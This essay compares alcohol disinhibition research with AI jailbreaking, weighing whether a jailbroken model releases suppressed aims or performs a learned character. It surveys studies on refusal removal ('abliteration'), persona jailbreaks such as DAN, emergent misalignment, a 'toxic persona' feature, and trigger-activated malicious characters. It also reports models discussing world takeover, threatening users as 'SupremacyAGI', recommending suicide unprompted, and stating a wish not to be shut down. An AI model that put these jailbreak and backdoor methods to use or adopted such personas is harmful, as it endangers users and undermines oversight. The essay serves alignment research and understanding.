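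The disinhibition account claims that a chemical removes the drinker's restraint and that the wish to act was already there. MacAndrew and Edgerton's idea of time out conflicts with the first claim but is compatible with the second, because social permission can release a wish just as a chemical can. So even if drunk people are following a script, they may still be acting on wishes they already had.

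Some learned drunken behaviour doesn't depend on a wish the person already had. The students in Pedersen and colleagues' experiment had no quarrel with their partner beforehand. If the results are right, the alcohol-related words made a vague comment seem like an insult, and only then did the students want to retaliate. The young Teton Sioux man who threw away his hat was copying drunks he had seen. He may already have wanted to seem like a grown man who drinks. If so, copying them gave him a way to act on that wish, even though he had never wanted to lose the hat.

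To tell these cases apart, we would need to know what the drinker wanted before he drank. If the dinner guest had complained about the vulgar house in his diary for years, drink or the excuse it gave him released an opinion he already had. If he had never thought about the house, and drunk men in his circle always mock the host's taste, the insult probably came from the script. He might also have resented the host's money for years and learned from other drunks to express that resentment by insulting his furniture. Lang and colleagues' questionnaire about guilt came closest to checking this in advance, but it measured how strongly the men disapproved of looking at the slides, not how much they wanted to look at them.

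## Does a jailbroken model release something suppressed or perform a character?

Nobody has a record of what a drunk person thought before drinking, but developers can keep a copy of a language model from before they trained it to refuse any requests. That copy can already produce hostile characters, so in one sense a jailbreak does bring out something that was there before. But the same copy can also produce kind, dull and deranged characters, so it is hard to call any of them the model's true self. The main disagreement is over whether an agent with aims of its own lies behind the characters.

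### How developers make an assistant

A language model calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers first pre-train it by adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting the text in a vast collection of books, articles, code and online conversations. The result is called a base model.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model helping to write a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what each character wants and knows. A model trained on a great deal of such text learns to produce many personas, or characters with consistent traits.

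A base model makes a poor assistant. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about Germany and Italy, since lists of such questions are common online. If the question appears in a conversation between a user and an assistant, the most likely continuation is an answer.

Developers then train the model on conversations of this kind, a stage they call post-training. In 2022 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described how it first trained a model on conversations written by people, then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's replies and adjusted the weights to make the kind of reply the contractors preferred more likely. A model also learns to refuse during post-training. A base model will explain how to make an illegal drug if the preceding text leads up to an explanation, so developers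 train the assistant to decline politely.

A jailbreak gets the model to comply with such requests anyway, either through its input or by a change to its weights.

### The release reading

The release reading holds that the assistant's good manners are a mask and that jailbreaking shows what training had hidden. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, gave an early statement of this view in a newsletter post that Communications of the ACM republished. He called ChatGPT's guardrails "only skin deep" and wrote that "some serious darkness still lies within".

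Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of the AI company AE Studio made the same claim in the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2025. After they spent twenty minutes and $10 on OpenAI's developer platform, GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, brought up planting backdoors in White House computers and killing ethnic groups. They concluded that "disturbing tendencies lie beneath" the model's safety training. MindBlog's *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (2025) reprints the opening of their article.

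They wrote that GPT-4o produced all this with "its usual helpful cheer", a detail that fits the mask metaphor rather badly. If the cheerful manner were the mask, we might expect it to disappear when the hostility appeared. A hostile agent could be cheerful, but then its cheerfulness isn't evidence of what training had hidden.

### The script reading

On the script reading, a jailbroken model performs a character it learned from text, often the unrestrained machine of science fiction. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, accept that jailbreaks show the base model can produce disagreeable characters, because it learned from all kinds of human behaviour, but they deny that this reveals "an entity with its own agenda". In their view, a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath.

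"Role play with large language models" compares a chatbot's character to the secret object in a game of twenty questions. A human player chooses an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, so it may name a different object if the user regenerates the final answer. A threatening reply may likewise come from one of many characters that would fit the conversation so far. If a model had a grudge that training was holding back, we would expect the same grudge to appear each time the reply was regenerated.

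One example is from February 2024, when, according to Understanding AI, a user complained to Microsoft's Copilot about its new name, "SupremacyAGI", and about a legal duty to worship it. Neither existed. In typical replies, Copilot insisted on the name, called itself the user's master and threatened people who objected with torture and death. The user had supplied the role, and the rest probably came from science fiction in Copilot's training text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) traced one early assistant's stated wish not to be shut down largely to the same kind of source.

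A forum post, *Stop calling it “jailbreaking” ChatGPT*, objects to the word because it implies a real character locked inside a fake one. According to the post, training made the careful assistant the easiest character to reach, and a jailbreak reaches a different mask that is "in no way more 'true'". *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) compares some jailbreaking with coercive control in abusive relationships, and likewise argues that it imposes an identity on a model instead of revealing one.

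A commenter on the post argued that jailbreaking releases something suppressed. In the commenter's view, a researcher who got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to call him an enemy showed that it was not friendly below the surface, and a model that admits to a murderous plan has revealed its aims. The commenter is right that people should care what a model can be brought to do. But the same method gets models to answer as Italian mobsters, and nobody concludes from this that the models were mobsters beforehand.

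Performed hostility can still be dangerous. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot can send email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to look unimportant in practice. Whether a jailbreak releases something suppressed or prompts a performance matters more for predicting when a model will misbehave.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues named this line of thought the persona selection model in a post on the alignment blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They propose that pre-training teaches a language model many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, understanding that character is the best way to predict what the system will do.

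Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. This would explain why models that researchers trained to put security flaws into code went on to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more likely. The training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for flawed code, since writing it was then just following instructions.

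In the strictest version of the idea, training works like updating probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model assigns odds of 9 to 1 that the Assistant is helpful rather than hostile. Each polite refusal in training is ten times more likely to come from a helpful character than from a hostile one. After three such examples, the odds against a hostile Assistant are 9 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 9,000 to 1. Someone then enters a text that is 3,000 times more likely to occur in a story about a hostile machine than in a conversation with a helpful one. The odds fall to 3 to 1, and the hostile character will appear about a quarter of the time.

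Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, but it shows why the two readings are not simple opposites. The model in the example learned the hostile character from text, and training then suppressed it, making it very unlikely without deleting it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, also describes post-training as "suppressing" harmful responses. The same may be true of the dinner guest, if he learned from other drunks how to insult a host and from his parents not to.

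The view that a jailbreak releases something suppressed therefore makes a distinct claim only if it means that something in the model was pushing to get out. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether a model could contain anything like that.

| View | What lies behind the Assistant | What a jailbreak could expose |
|---|---|---|
| **Shoggoth** | An alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons | The agent and its aims |
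| **Actor** | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant | That character |
| **Router** | A simple mechanism that picks characters to serve some goal, such as keeping users engaged | Another character, never the mechanism itself |
| **Narrative** | A story in which the Assistant may, for example, become corrupt | A later chapter |
| **Operating system** | Nothing with aims of its own | Another character |

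AI researchers often draw a language model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a small smiling mask. This image is the purest version of the idea that a jailbreak releases something suppressed. The operating system view is the purest version of the idea that a jailbroken model performs a character, because it treats the model as having no more aims of its own than the laws of physics do.

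### Looking for an agent behind the characters

If the Assistant were a mask worn by a shoggoth, an agent with goals of its own, those goals might show when the model is not playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, and the model continued it as if it were a line in a programmer's file. They report that models in this situation typically show no more sign of coherent goals than base models do, which counts against the strongest shoggoth views. A defender could reply that an agent able to play the Assistant could also play a text predictor. But if both goals and their absence count as signs of the agent, no observation could count against the view.

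Other results show that post-training does affect what the model writes outside the Assistant's turns. In one test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it will get a simple probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. When the researchers had the model write the rest of the user's message, including the result of the toss, it wrote heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, the model usually favoured the result that led to the task it prefers as the Assistant, while its base model typically gave the two results roughly equal odds.

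On the shoggoth view, the language model itself has acquired preferences, while on the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters. Either way, the Assistant's own dislike of doing harm appeared outside its lines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its good manners are a mask.

The evidence on refusal gives more support to the release reading. Researchers find a few internal patterns in trained models that are absent from the base models, under 1 per cent in one study, and these often relate to refusing requests. This suggests that developers add some restraint instead of only choosing a restrained character. Marks and colleagues think that none of these observations helps much in choosing among the views. They also expect that much heavier post-training could give models aims that don't belong to any character, but post-training grew a great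 deal during 2025 and they had not noticed their theory's predictions getting worse.

### What each reading predicts

In ordinary jailbreaks, the user overcomes the model's refusals and suggests misconduct at the same time, so both readings predict bad behaviour. Their predictions differ when only one of these happens.

| | Release reading | Script reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusals removed, nothing suggests misconduct** | Hostile aims appear unasked, even in ordinary tasks | The model complies with harmful requests but otherwise behaves like its usual self |
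| **Misconduct suggested, refusals intact** | Little changes, because the restraint is still there | The model writes as a villain but still refuses harmful requests |

Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, then let the model continue. The model wrote that its goal was making paperclips, the stock example of a rogue machine's goal in stories about AI takeover. It then gave the user a harmless answer to an ordinary question. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded a wish for paperclips. The cliché is easy to explain if the model was following a familiar script, whereas the release reading requires its hidden goal to match the most famous example in the literature by coincidence.

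This is a single example, though, and the phrase presupposed a secret. It shows that suggestion can produce a villain, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

It is hard to remove a model's refusals without also suggesting how it should behave. If someone removes them by training the model on harmful answers, the persona selection model also predicts a nastier Assistant, because the answers are evidence of a nasty character. Hostility would then fit both the release reading and the character reading. A defender of the release reading could also explain away good behaviour by saying that the friendly manner is another part of the mask, which removing refusals leaves in place. A fair experimenter would have to remove the refusals without showing the model any misconduct, and say in advance which other restraints should go with them.

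### Where the comparison with alcohol fails

A jailbreak that tells a model its rules no longer apply is most like a placebo drink. The sentence is both the supposed intoxicant and the message that the model has taken it, so a prompt cannot separate the drug from the information about it, as a balanced placebo experiment does.

Imitating drunkenness can have a strong placebo effect on a model. *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026) found that five models became easier to jailbreak and more likely to leak private information when made to write as if drunk. Other imitations of intoxication seem to have weaker effects. *People are paying to get ChatGPT high on ket and coke* (Ross, 2025) reports that a Swedish company, Pharmaicy, charges $30 or more for "code-based drugs" for chatbots. According to Sify, even enthusiastic users accept that the chatbot isn't really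 intoxicated, and the chatbot still refuses illegal requests.

Some prompts do act more like a drug. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, and these strings are unlikely to work by describing a character for the model to play. Marks and colleagues think they exploit faults in the language model, so that it portrays the Assistant badly. They compare this to changing a character's behaviour by "intoxicating the story's author". But once the reply has begun to comply, more compliance is the most likely continuation, so the model is soon following the script set by its own reply more than responding to the string's drug-like effect.

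A model has no drug state separate from what it reads unless someone changes its weights or its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) changed the activations. They first had three openly available models answer questions as each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the activations. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the Assistant. The researchers then pushed the activations away from the Assistant while the models wrote. A slight push made the models more likely to claim that they were the lawyer or researcher they had been told to play. A harder push often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

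Neither result looks like a hidden agent emerging. But Lu and colleagues defined the direction of the push as the difference between the Assistant and the average of the other characters, so it is not very surprising that pushing that way produced other characters. A hidden agent unlike any of the 275 characters might be found in a direction they did not try.

Lu and colleagues also found nearly the same pattern of characters in one model's base version, which suggests that the pattern carries over from pre-training. The base version was processing answers that the trained version had written, which weakens this evidence a little. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. This fits either reading, since a jailbroken model could be releasing a suppressed agent or switching to another character.

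Alcohol's role as an excuse is harder to match in a jailbroken model. The dinner guest may speak more freely because he expects his friends to forgive him in the morning, but a model in a single conversation usually won't have to face anyone afterwards. It may have learned from fiction that drunk or liberated characters get away with things, but that would be part of the character rather than a reason for the model to adopt it.

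Changing a model's activations lets researchers create the equivalent of a group given alcohol without being told, which alcohol experimenters have struggled to do. Researchers who work with models don't have to disguise the taste of vodka or invent a sham drug to explain the dizziness. But the change may not stay hidden, because a model's own words become part of the text it continues from. Once it has written one strange sentence, that text provides much the same evidence of the change as a drinker gets from noticing his own slurred speech.

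## What happens when a model's refusals are removed, or it is told that they are?

Someone can change a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests without telling the model. They can also tell an unaltered model that its restraints are gone. Varying the change and the message separately gives the same four-group design as a balanced placebo experiment.

| | Told nothing | Told it is unrestrained |
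|---|---|---|
| **Refusals removed** | Like drinking alcohol without knowing it (antiplacebo) | Like ordinary drinking |
| **Refusals intact** | Like drinking tonic and knowing it (control) | Like drinking tonic and thinking it is vodka (placebo) |

This is only an analogy, and nobody seems to have published a full, controlled version of the experiment. The evidence comes from separate studies that each cover some of its conditions. They suggest that removing a model's refusals mostly makes it do more of what people ask and doesn't bring out a hostile agent, though its behaviour also changes in ways nobody asked for.

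*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that the internal pattern for a compliant character is largely separate from the pattern for refusing, so it makes sense to treat the two factors as distinct.

### A third explanation

An altered model may simply comply with whatever people ask, which is a third possible explanation of its behaviour alongside the release and script readings. It would write a poem or a plan to seize power on request, without wanting power or playing a villain. The three explanations predict different results.

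| Explanation | Refusals removed, told nothing | Refusals intact, told it is unrestrained | Refusals removed and told so |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Hostile aims appear unasked | Little changes | Hostile aims appear unasked |
| **Script** | Behaves like its usual self, but complies | Plays the unrestrained machine as far as its refusals allow | Plays the unrestrained machine in full |
| **Compliance** | Does harm only when asked | Little changes | Does harm only when asked |

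To separate them, the message has to say that the model is free without also suggesting any crimes.

### Two copies of Gemma left to talk

In 2026, someone with a single graphics card ran the closest thing to the four-group experiment. They compared the ordinary version of Gemma 4 31B, a model that Google lets anyone download, with a version that somebody else had altered so that it rarely refused. Each version talked to itself for up to 50 turns, or until it produced the same message six times in a row.

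Every conversation began with an instruction to be a helpful assistant and with an opening message that only one of the two speakers saw. The other saw just the reply. Some openings were neutral, such as an offer of complete freedom to pursue whatever the model wanted. Others told the model that its training constraints had been lifted, or that it had escaped its training. The most pointed told it to feel free to "scheme, deceive, or harm".

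After the neutral offer of freedom, both copies, each talking to itself, tended to end up in the same loop of blissful farewells. This is a fairly good test of the release reading, because the altered copy had up to 50 turns to pursue anything it liked. It was also reading its own words throughout, so any hostile message would have made another more likely.

The alteration had evidently changed the copy's vocabulary, although the conversations went much the same way. The experimenter trained simple programs to identify which copy had produced a conversation. One that used only the lengths of the messages and how often the conversation got stuck was right about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Another, which counted words and pairs of words, was right about 80 per cent of the time.

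The copies became easier to tell apart as the openings suggested more harm. The experimenter also used a program to flag unsafe content, and most of the flagged messages came from conversations that began with the invitation to scheme. In those conversations, the ordinary copy quickly raised safety concerns, while the altered copy joined in and discussed how to take control of the world from humans. The experimenter read the flagged messages and found none particularly disturbing.

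All three explanations can account for the altered copy's scheming, so the other openings are more informative. If the script explanation is right, we might expect the opening about escaping its training to produce some villainy, but the program seems to have flagged little in the response. This slightly favours compliance. The evidence is weak because a program that looks for dangerous content may not flag a melodramatic speech about freedom.

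The altered copy probably treated "feel free" as a request, because developers train chatbots to treat almost any message as one, and a person who opens a conversation by mentioning schemes presumably wants to read about them. A defender of the release reading could object that the phrase only gives permission, and that if we tell a man he is free to hit somebody and he does it at once, we suspect that he wanted to. But the neutral offer gave the altered copy even wider permission, and it didn't use that to scheme.

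The experiment has serious limits. It tested one model, in a compressed version with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The copies could only talk, and talking about a takeover is very different from attempting one. The experimenter drew no firm conclusion and thought it unsurprising that the altered copy schemed when invited to.

Participants may also not believe what they are told. An ordinary model may treat the claim that it has escaped its training as a game or a trick, and the experiment will then understate the message's effect, as it does when drinkers see through a placebo. Removing refusals could make this problem worse, because a model that no longer objects to requests may also be less likely to object to a false statement about itself. The altered copy would then play along more readily than the ordinary one, and a researcher might mistake its credulity for hidden aims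 released by the message.

### What else changes when refusals go

The experimenter also warned that the altered copy might differ because of accidental damage. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) investigated this possibility. Abliteration is a common way to remove refusals from models that anyone can download, and its users usually say it changes nothing else. Fafuła looked for side effects using a task that gave the models nothing to refuse.

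Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read reports and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. It also had to state its confidence and write a "confession", one sentence of evidence against its own decision. Fafuła used 60 companies over 18 weeks and had each model make every decision five times, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model. He tested ordinary and altered copies of two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The ordinary copies made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing.

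| Change after removing refusals | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price will rise | 12.2 percentage points more | 7.4 percentage points more |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.008 lower | 0.109 higher |
| Length of the confession | 4.0 words longer | 7.4 words longer |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | 3.68 down to 2.73 | 3.46 down to 1.29 |

The rising market can't explain the extra optimism, because each altered copy read the same reports as its ordinary counterpart. Both altered copies were also more optimistic than their counterparts in weeks when the market fell, and they were no better at predicting prices. The alteration doesn't seem to have made the models generally incompetent, since every answer came in the required format and the two Qwen copies followed the instructions equally well.

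Fafuła concludes that the change is "not liberation but collateral damage", for two reasons. The ordinary models never refused, so he thinks refusals cannot have been holding back any optimism. He would also expect a model's confidence to rise if removing refusals disinhibited it, but Gemma's fell.

Neither reason is quite as strong as he suggests. Refusal training may make a model cautious in general, and that caution could affect a prediction about share prices without producing a refusal. A model that lost this caution might well use fewer words of doubt and predict more rises. Gemma's confidence fell by less than a hundredth of the scale, so it would be fairer to say that one model became more confident and the other hardly changed. Disinhibition also needn't affect every model alike. Some people become loud when they drink and others become tearful, and believers in the disinhibition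 account have never seen this as a problem for it.

Still, Fafuła's results make the release reading harder to test. If removing refusals also changes how a model predicts share prices, then the removal affects more than refusals, and any odd behaviour in the altered model could be a side effect. A hostile agent would also have no obvious reason to hide optimism about Polish companies. That optimism might come from a more general tendency to be positive or agreeable, which Fafuła mentions as a possibility and which would be close to the compliance explanation.

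Some apparent side effects of removing refusals have other causes. The altered Gemma copy came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the right file. In an earlier pilot, he compared two copies compressed in different ways, and the altered one seemed to have stopped expressing doubt. With clean copies, the altered Gemma used fewer words of doubt but reported slightly less confidence. Similar faults could also have caused some of the differences between the two copies that talked to themselves.

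His own study is a draft, and it tested one task in Polish on altered copies from a single supplier. Only one of the three predictions he registered in advance, the one about optimism, held up as written. He settled the list of doubt words after the experiment had begun, which makes that result more tentative.

### A model that nobody trained to refuse

For internal tests, OpenAI uses a version of GPT-4o that it never trained to refuse harmful requests. This model had no refusals to remove, so removing them could not have accidentally damaged it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) gave it 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, taken from Betley and colleagues' work on models trained to write insecure code. The questions ranged from what the model would do if it ruled the world to a user simply saying that they felt bored.

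Another model graded the answers, counting one as "misaligned" if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The version of GPT-4o without refusal training gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time. These fell into a few narrow areas and did not show malice across the questions in general. In about half of them, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

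Simple compliance doesn't explain these alarming answers, because the users hadn't asked for anything like them. At first sight they fit the release reading, in which harmful behaviour appears even when nobody asks for it, once nothing holds it back.

But besides not training this model to refuse, OpenAI had rewarded it for answering every question, including requests for cruel insults and for instructions for self-harm and other dangerous activities. Wang and colleagues think the bad answers probably generalised from this training. That seems right, because the model misbehaved in areas that closely match what it had learned to answer. A model often rewarded for discussing self-harm may bring it up when a user sounds unhappy. If the training had uncovered a general wish to hurt people, we would expect to see it in the answers to the questions about power and about human beings as well.

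The test could have missed a milder kind of hidden aim. The grader did not count an answer as misaligned merely for expressing a desire for more power, as long as the model proposed nothing malicious or illegal. The 7 per cent figure is good evidence that refusals were not holding back a malicious model, but weaker evidence that the model did not want power.

Further training made the narrow faults worse. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on harmless answers written by people, or on examples of cheating at programming tasks, its score rose to as much as three times the original level, but the bad answers were still mostly of the same few types.

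Training on bad advice had a different effect. Wang and colleagues took the ordinary GPT-4o and the version without refusal training, and trained both on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became broadly malicious to a similar degree. The bad advice seems to have taught both models to behave like a bad character, as the script reading would predict. If refusal training had been suppressing malice already present in the model, the version without that training should have become more malicious than the other.

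The exception came when the researchers used rewards instead of examples. They took two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, one with the usual safety training and one without it. Each version wrote its own answers, and the researchers rewarded the wrong ones. The version without safety training became substantially more malicious. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. It can only earn a reward for a bad answer if it produces one, and a model with no safety training will probably do that more often. Safety training did restrain something here, but it may have been a readiness to give bad answers, which the rewards then turned into malice. Both versions became malicious only after they were rewarded for wrong answers.

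### Knowing that a request is harmful

Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found in *Behind Harmful Compliance* that some altered models still judge the harmful requests they comply with to be harmful, while others have largely lost that judgement.

The models that keep their judgement resemble the men in Grenoble who took revenge with hot sauce and seem to have known that it looked bad. We would expect a model to keep its judgement if an alteration had changed how it responds to harmful requests and left most of the rest alone. Keeping its judgement also fits the release reading, since a hidden agent would presumably recognise harm. It does not rule out a learned character, because villains in fiction usually know that they are villains.

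Giving a model a role can also weaken its refusals, as happened when Shetty and colleagues made models write as if drunk. This fits the script interpretation better than the other two. Microsoft's Copilot, in its role as "SupremacyAGI", is also comparable to the placebo drinkers, because as far as anyone knows, nobody had removed its refusals.

The table sets the main results against the three explanations.

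| Result | Release | Script | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Gemma, offered freedom, says farewell like the ordinary copy | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Altered Gemma, invited to scheme, joins in | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Openings about escape or lifted constraints lead to little flagged content | Poor fit | Rather poor fit | Good fit |
| Altered models predict more rises in share prices | Possible, if training had added general caution | Not predicted | Possible, if the models became more agreeable |
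| GPT-4o without refusal training suggests suicide unasked | Partial fit | Partial fit | Poor fit |
| Bad advice makes GPT-4o equally malicious with or without refusal training | Poor fit | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Some altered models still judge requests to be harmful | Good fit | Possible | Good fit |
| Models become less safe when made to write as if drunk | Poor fit | Good fit | Poor fit |

Compliance is the simplest explanation of how altered models respond to harmful requests. It can't explain why a model would produce something harmful without being asked, or why playing a drunk would make a model less careful. Training and the characters a model has learned explain those results better.

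Compliance and the script reading are also closer than they appear in the table. An assistant that has stopped refusing may otherwise still be the same character. A merely compliant model responds only to requests, while a model following a script also responds to cues in the situation. To tell them apart, researchers would have to suggest a role without requesting any harm.

They could give all four groups a dull job, such as sorting a company's email, and leave an opportunity for sabotage that nobody mentions. Half of the models would first read a message saying that their restraints were gone. If removing refusals releases hostile aims, the altered models should take the opportunity whether or not they have read the message. If models follow a script, sabotage should appear mainly among those that have read it. If models simply do what they are asked, all of them should just sort the email.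 Because of the side effects that Fafuła found, the researchers would also need copies altered to a similar extent in a way unrelated to refusal. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether an altered model misbehaved because it had lost its refusals or because its weights had been changed at all.

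## Where would a model learn how an unrestrained AI behaves?

If a jailbroken model is following a script, it must have learned the script from text, and researchers should be able to find traces of it inside the model. They have found internal patterns that work rather like characters, and have shown that changing the text about AI that a model is given changes its predictions of what an AI would do. But the most villainous pattern found so far seems to come largely from writing about nasty people rather than machines.

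### How to look for a character in a model

A direction is a particular combination of a model's activations, which may be high for some texts and low for others. Researchers look for a direction that is high whenever a text is, for example, sarcastic. This is only a correlation, so they then add the direction to the activations, or subtract it, while the model writes. If adding it makes the model sarcastic and subtracting it makes the model earnest, the direction probably helps produce sarcasm.

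Wang and colleagues used this method to find out why training GPT-4o on bad advice had made it broadly malicious. They trained a second program to break the base model's activations down into about 2.1 million directions, called features, of which only 64 are active at a time. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice or insecure code, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that made it most malicious. Weakening these features made the retrained models behave better.

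### The "toxic persona"

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable people. In one of the strongest examples, two German airmen of the Second World War joke about their raids. When the researchers strengthened the feature, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. For example, it responded to an offer of one wish with "unlimited control over the lives of all people".

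Training adjusts a model to make the example answers more probable. Strengthening the toxic persona feature in ordinary GPT-4o made bad advice more probable and nearly all good advice less probable. Training on bad advice can therefore succeed partly by strengthening this feature, which also brings out the persona's other malicious behaviour.

Jailbreaks activate the feature too, particularly those in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 jailbreak prompts that people had used online and had another model pick out the ones that describe such a character in detail. They then tested how well the feature's peak activity separated these persona jailbreaks from the rest. The AUROC was 0.93, which means that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak would activate the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen other jailbreak about 93 times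 in 100. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. When they compared persona jailbreaks with harmless requests, the AUROC was 0.96.

The separation is strong, although prompt length may have contributed to it. Prompts that describe a character in detail are probably longer than most, and a longer prompt gives the feature more chances to reach a high peak. The figure also doesn't show that persona jailbreaks work by activating the feature. Other jailbreaks, such as the strings of near-gibberish, need a different explanation.

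The clearest sign of a script about AI in particular is in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. After Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of o3-mini for wrong answers, the models' reasoning sometimes mentioned other characters, including "AntiGPT" and "DAN". DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a character that users invented to jailbreak ChatGPT, so the models almost certainly learned the name from text about jailbreaks. But one model referred to a "bad boy" persona, which it could have learned from almost any kind of fiction.

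### What a feature's name leaves open

Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and observing its effects on the model, and someone else might choose a different name. "Cruel language" would fit many of the same examples, but Wang and colleagues prefer "persona" because the feature responds to prompts that set up a character and strengthening it gives the model's answers a consistent personality.

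However, some kinds of misconduct appeared without others, whereas we would expect a character's traits to appear together. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not make more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for satire did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the whole pattern of misconduct in any of the retrained models.

Of the other nine features, six relate to sarcasm or something close to it, such as scathing reviews and descriptions of what not to do, and three relate to fiction and storytelling. Some of the retrained models' bad advice may therefore be closer to parody than malice. This fits the script reading better than the release reading, because a hidden agent with aims of its own would have no obvious reason to be sarcastic.

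The method may favour the script reading. Wang and colleagues derived their features from the base model's response to pre-training text, so they were looking for patterns that existed before post-training. Marks and colleagues similarly caution that their own evidence may overstate the importance of learned characters, because patterns that a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones.

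The toxic persona feature also does not account for all malicious answers. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary answers written by people, which made it slightly incoherent. It then gave some malicious answers even though the feature was not very active.

### Training a character directly

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning a character makes a model more malicious than learning mistakes does. They used two fairly small models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They trained some copies on replies an evil character might give to ordinary questions about health, careers and cars, and others on Wang and colleagues' wrong answers.

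The evil replies made the models much more malicious but hardly changed their scores on a test of general knowledge. The wrong answers lowered those scores and produced almost no malice. Su and colleagues conclude that the malice came from a change in disposition rather than damaged knowledge, though they don't claim that character is the only cause of such failures.

We would expect a model trained on a villain's lines to talk like a villain. More interestingly, the evil character also appeared in answers about subjects the training didn't cover. The other half of the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, since the same wrong answers had made GPT-4o broadly malicious. Perhaps a larger model is better at inferring what sort of person gives bad advice, but we can't tell from this experiment.

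Su and colleagues also taught models to show a character only on cue. They used 500 training examples in which the user's message began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and the reply was malicious, and another 500 with no trigger and a harmless reply. The trained models showed the character strongly after the trigger and behaved almost normally without it. So a disposition that stays hidden until a single word releases it can still have been learned from text.

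### Distance from the Assistant

To test whether persona jailbreaks work by changing the model's character, an experimenter can keep the character fixed without changing the prompt. Lu and colleagues, who had measured how far 275 characters lie from the Assistant, did roughly this. They first gave three models 1,100 prompts, each combining a harmful question with an instruction to play someone likely to answer it. Depending on the model, 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the questions alone.

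In two of the models, the researchers then set a minimum for how Assistant-like the activations could be. If the minimum is 5 and the activations fall to 3, the method adds 2 in the Assistant's direction, but it leaves activations at 7 unchanged. The method cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without making the models worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

These jailbreaks therefore seem to work largely by moving the model away from the Assistant. But roughly 26 to 35 per cent of the answers would still have been harmful, so either the limit was too loose or the jailbreaks also work in some other way.

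Lu and colleagues had models play each of the 275 characters and then asked harmful questions. Models gave more harmful answers when playing characters further from the Assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, but distance accounts for only about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The choice of character clearly mattered as well, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant. This is a good argument for the script reading, because if the Assistant were a mask over a single hostile self, a model should behave worse the further it gets from the Assistant, whichever character it is playing.

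The Assistant also seems to come from writing about people. When Lu and colleagues steered base models toward the Assistant and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the models wrote more about supportive professions such as therapy and consulting. The idea that the Assistant is an AI seems to have come from post-training.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Testing whether text about AI supplies part of the script requires training models on different accounts of AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four language models of 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by commercial standards. Nobody could run the equivalent experiment on drinking, which would mean bringing up children on different stories about drunks to see how they later drank.

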